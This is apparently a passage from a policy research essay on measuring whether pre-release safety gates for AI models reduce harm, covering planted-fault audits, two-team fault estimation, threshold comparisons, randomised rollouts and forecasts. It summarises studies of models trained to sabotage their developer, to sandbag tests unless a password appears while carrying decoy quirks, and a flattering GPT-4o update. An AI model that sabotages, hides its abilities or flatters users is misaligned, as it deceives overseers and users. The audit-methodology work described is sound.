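Developers release far too few frontier models for a study of this size. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that developers would have released a total of about 30 notable models above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and just over 200 by the start of 2030. It expected only about 11 models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the computing power of the largest one. At that rate, collecting 860 releases would take 78 years. Epoch AI counts only new training runs. Including every later update would raise the numbers, but updates to one model share many of its faults.

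A company with 30 small AI applications, each updated weekly, makes 1,560 releases a year and would reach 860 in under seven months. But if it gives a gate to 15 applications and not the other 15, those releases will provide less evidence, because releases of the same application tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.05, the correction for related prompts reduces a year's 1,560 releases to the equivalent of about 440 independent ones. Thirty applications could never provide the equivalent of more than 600, however long the study ran. The company can avoid most of this problem by deciding at random, for each update, whether to apply the gate.

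Counting releases can show whether gates prevent fairly common harms from application updates. Disasters from frontier models are too rare for this method, so researchers have to test separately each step by which a gate is supposed to reduce harm.

### Planted faults

A gate's records show the faults it caught but not the ones it missed. To measure its catch rate, researchers can plant known faults in some candidate versions, mix these versions with clean ones, and send them all through the gate without telling the testers which is which. If the people who approve releases don't know either, the study also shows whether test results change decisions.

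Developers have tested audits on models with planted faults, but only on a small scale. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of such models, cites an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a blind trial of a lighter version of its own pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. As the title indicates, the audit could catch a saboteur that wasn't trained to hide. But even catching all three saboteurs would be compatible with a true catch rate of 37%.

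Testers did much worse against faults designed to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers tried to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities. Another team had trained two of the models to score badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team could give any of the five models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the testers. After 160 hours, the testers had classified only one model correctly. A gate that relied on their judgments would have blocked all three harmless models and released one of the two that hid their abilities. Taylor and colleagues caution that the exercise was too small to estimate catch rates.

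Clean versions are essential in such a study because a gate that blocks everything catches every fault. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) had an AI auditor look for hidden quirks in a model that had none. The auditor correctly found nothing in only 8% of attempts with one way of questioning the model, and in about half of attempts with two others.

Researchers also need to check that models with planted faults actually show them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its supposed fault in more than half its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so a gate that approved the other six might have been correct.

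A bank could easily plant faults in its prompts, for instance by deleting the line about unrecognised payments. If it planted 30 and its gate caught 24, the true catch rate for faults of that kind would probably be between 63% and 90%. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so developers should also test their gates with real faults from the past. Putting OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update through its current gate would be a weak test, because OpenAI has promised to add checks for that fault. A fault from another company would be a better test.

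### Two independent test teams

Researchers can also estimate how many natural faults a gate missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams test the same version separately. Team A finds 24 faults and team B finds 19, of which 9 are on both lists. Team B therefore found 9 of team A's 24, or 37.5%. If it was equally likely to find any fault, its 19 should be about 37.5% of the total, which would be about 51. A standard correction for small numbers, the Chapman estimator, gives

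(24 + 1) × (19 + 1) / (9 + 1) − 1 = 49

The teams found 34 different faults between them, so they probably missed about 15. The 95% interval for the total runs from 33 to 65, so they could have missed anywhere from none to about 30. If team A consists of the gate's own testers, the gate's catch rate is roughly 47%, because team A found 9 of the 19 faults that team B found.

The method underestimates the total if both teams find the same easy faults, as *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) warns in applying the formula to two classifiers. Suppose a version has 40 obvious faults and 40 obscure ones. Each team finds 20 of the obvious faults, with 10 in common, and none of the obscure ones. The formula gives a total of 39, which is close to the number of obvious faults but only about half of the true total of 80.

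Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a method for estimating how many AI agent actions went unlogged, using a problem where the true number was known. When the method compared activity logs with the final state of the system, its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. (Another 23 runs failed quality checks.) When it compared two logs that lost data in the same outages, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and nothing in the output revealed the problem.

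Two test teams should therefore work as differently as possible. One could attack the system by hand while the other replays real conversations. They also need a rule for when two reports count as the same fault. In one of Theodoro's experiments, matching records by what they described, rather than by an exact identifier, cut the share of intervals containing the true number from 95% to 40%.

### Releases near the pass mark

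Luck often decides whether a version scores just above or just below a pass mark, so the versions on either side should be similar in quality. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) applies this idea to volunteer fact-checkers on the social network X. It compares those whose first note scored just high enough to be published with those whose first note narrowly missed.

The idea is hard to apply to gates because nobody uses a blocked version, so researchers can't see what harm it would have done. They can instead track harm to each product's customers, who get a new version if it narrowly passes but keep the old one until engineers have a fix if it narrowly fails. If customers come to less harm in the two months after narrow fails than after narrow passes, blocking those versions helped. This tests whether changing the release decision reduces harm, but only for versions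 near the pass mark, so it can't show how much harm a gate prevents by blocking terrible ones.

The comparison also fails if developers can raise a score just enough to pass. In *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of public contracts in Colombia, contract values clustered at a legal threshold, and the cluster moved whenever the threshold did. In the bank's fraud test, many scores of exactly 196 out of 200 and hardly any of 195 would suggest that engineers were retesting until they passed. Researchers should therefore use each version's first score. They can also leave out the scores closest to the pass mark and see if the result changes, as *The Causal Effect of First-Time Academic Failure on University Dropout* (2026) did because examiners might have used their discretion there.

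A pass mark can also change how developers work on every version, including those that score far from it. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, reanalysed a trial in Malawi that paid students about $10 for an exam score in the top 15%. Comparing students just above and below the cutoff suggested that receiving the money improved their later results. But the trial also had a control group that was offered no award, and Imai and colleagues used it to estimate that having the target lowered later results by more than twice as much as the money raised them, perhaps because it discouraged students who thought they couldn't reach it.

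A gate could make developers more careful, or it could lead them to train models for the test. To measure this, a company with many products could randomly assign some a pass mark of 96% and others 98%, then compare the harm from all the products in each group.

### Staggered start dates

When some companies have to adopt gates earlier than others, researchers can compare how harm changes in the two groups. Suppose harmful replies fall from 12 to 8 per 100,000 at companies with a new gate, and from 11 to 10 at companies that don't have one yet. The gate's estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, 3 per 100,000. This design measures the gate's overall effect on harm, including harm from releases that bypass the gate. Researchers have to assume that harm would have changed by the same amount in both groups if neither had adopted a gate.

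Current AI laws make poor natural experiments. New York's law will start a year after California's, but New York is a weak comparison group because the same few developers sell the same models in both states. The EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will start eight months before those for systems inside other products, but a tool that ranks job applicants has little in common with the safety system of a lift. Companies will also prepare before the rules start, so comparing releases before and after the start date would understate any effect.

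Reporting rules also make incident counts hard to compare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that reporting periods for serious incidents aren't comparable across jurisdictions. For example, Indian guidelines allow six hours, while a Brazilian resolution for the courts allows 72. And if a law introduces gates and incident reporting on the same day, recorded incidents will jump even if harm falls. To evaluate its gate, a government could require incident reports starting a year before the gate takes effect.

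Abraham and colleagues tried a before-and-after analysis of policies on deepfakes, none of which was a release gate. Their measure of risk fell sharply after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but later policies such as the EU's AI Act had no effect or coincided with an increase. The database they used held very few deepfake incidents from before 2023, so the TikTok result rests on little data.

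### Random assignment

Random assignment deals with most of these problems because the groups differ only by chance. A company could randomly send half of its low-risk updates through a full gate and the other half through its usual checks, then compare the harm. This study would need 430 releases in each group, and it would give the clearest answer about the whole chain. Skipping the gate for a model that might help someone build a weapon would be wrong. The company should limit the experiment to changes it can reverse quickly.

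Companies can also release an approved version to a random group of users while the rest keep the old one. This tests whether the approved version is better in use. If the bank's old assistant mishandles 3% of fraud reports and the new one 1%, the bank needs about 770 reports in each group to detect the difference, which it would collect in just over three weeks. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, detecting a fall by half would take about 470,000 conversations in each group, which ChatGPT could easily supply but the bank couldn't.

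Each such rollout evaluates only one version, but after many of them a company would know how often its gate approved versions that turned out to be harmful. To find out how often the gate blocks good versions, the company could give some versions that it narrowly rejected to a few randomly chosen users, if the possible harm was small and the users had agreed.

Many companies already run trials like this, but they often measure the wrong thing. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that clicks and retention show whether a system serves the company's goals, not those of its users. In OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update, users seemed to like the version that flattered them. A trial that follows only users will also miss harm to other people, such as the victims of a hacker who uses the model.

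### Published forecasts

A developer can also publish a forecast of how a version will behave, then let someone else check it after release. This shows whether the gate's tests predict real behaviour. It suits frontier models because a single release can provide dozens of results. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4.

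Forecasting the chance of crossing a pass mark would help with release decisions. A developer might forecast a 20% chance that more than 50 in 100,000 replies will contain invented search results. Across many 20% forecasts, the predicted event should happen about one time in five. A common way to score each forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a useful forecaster should average well below that.

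Developers could improve their scores by forecasting only easy questions, so a regulator or another outsider should choose the questions. An outsider should also grade the real replies, because a developer's own grader could make the same mistakes before and after release. Good forecasts show that a gate produces useful information, but a company could correctly predict that a release will be harmful and go ahead anyway.

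### Results that would count against gates

Researchers should decide before each study which results would count against gates.

| Study | What it tests | Result that would count against gates |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Detection, and decisions if approvers don't know which versions are faulty | Gates block clean versions about as often as seriously faulty ones |
| Two test teams | Detection | Independent teams keep finding serious faults that gates missed |
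| Near the pass mark | Whether blocking a version reduces harm | Customers come to as much harm after a narrow fail as after a narrow pass |
| Staggered start dates | The whole chain | Harm falls just as much where no gate has started |
| Random assignment of updates | The whole chain | Gated updates do as much harm as the others, or delays do more harm than the gate prevents |
| Published forecasts | Whether tests predict behaviour | Forecasts are no better than assuming that nothing will change |

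A small study that finds no difference doesn't show that gates are ineffective. With 100 releases in each group, researchers would miss a real fall from 10% to 5% in the share of releases that are harmful about 73% of the time. They should report the range of effects that their data allow, and call a gate ineffective only if that range excludes any reduction large enough to matter.

### Data that developers and regulators would have to share

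Most companies could run the planted-fault study alone. The other designs need data from several companies, or an outsider to check the results:

- a list of all releases, including blocked and abandoned ones, with dates and what changed
- every test score, including failed first attempts, and the pass mark at the time
- the number of users and conversations for each version, by country
- incidents and complaints, linked to the version responsible
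- how much monitoring each version received, and how the company found each problem
- forecasts with a date that the company can't alter
- a random sample of conversations that outside reviewers can grade under privacy rules

Current laws supply little of this. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's incident reports will go to different authorities, with no duty to combine or publish them. The California and New York laws cover only a few developers and the most serious events. Incident reports also need to identify the release, and the draft form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) would help because it includes the model's version and release date. For AI agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers also keep activity logs and information about the tools an agent used.

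Companies have a reason to keep such data private. California is already using OpenAI's reported count of lost-control incidents against the company in court. India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database where reports carry no threat of a penalty. A regulator could offer the same protection to companies that join a study, and have an independent body hold the raw data and publish only the combined results.
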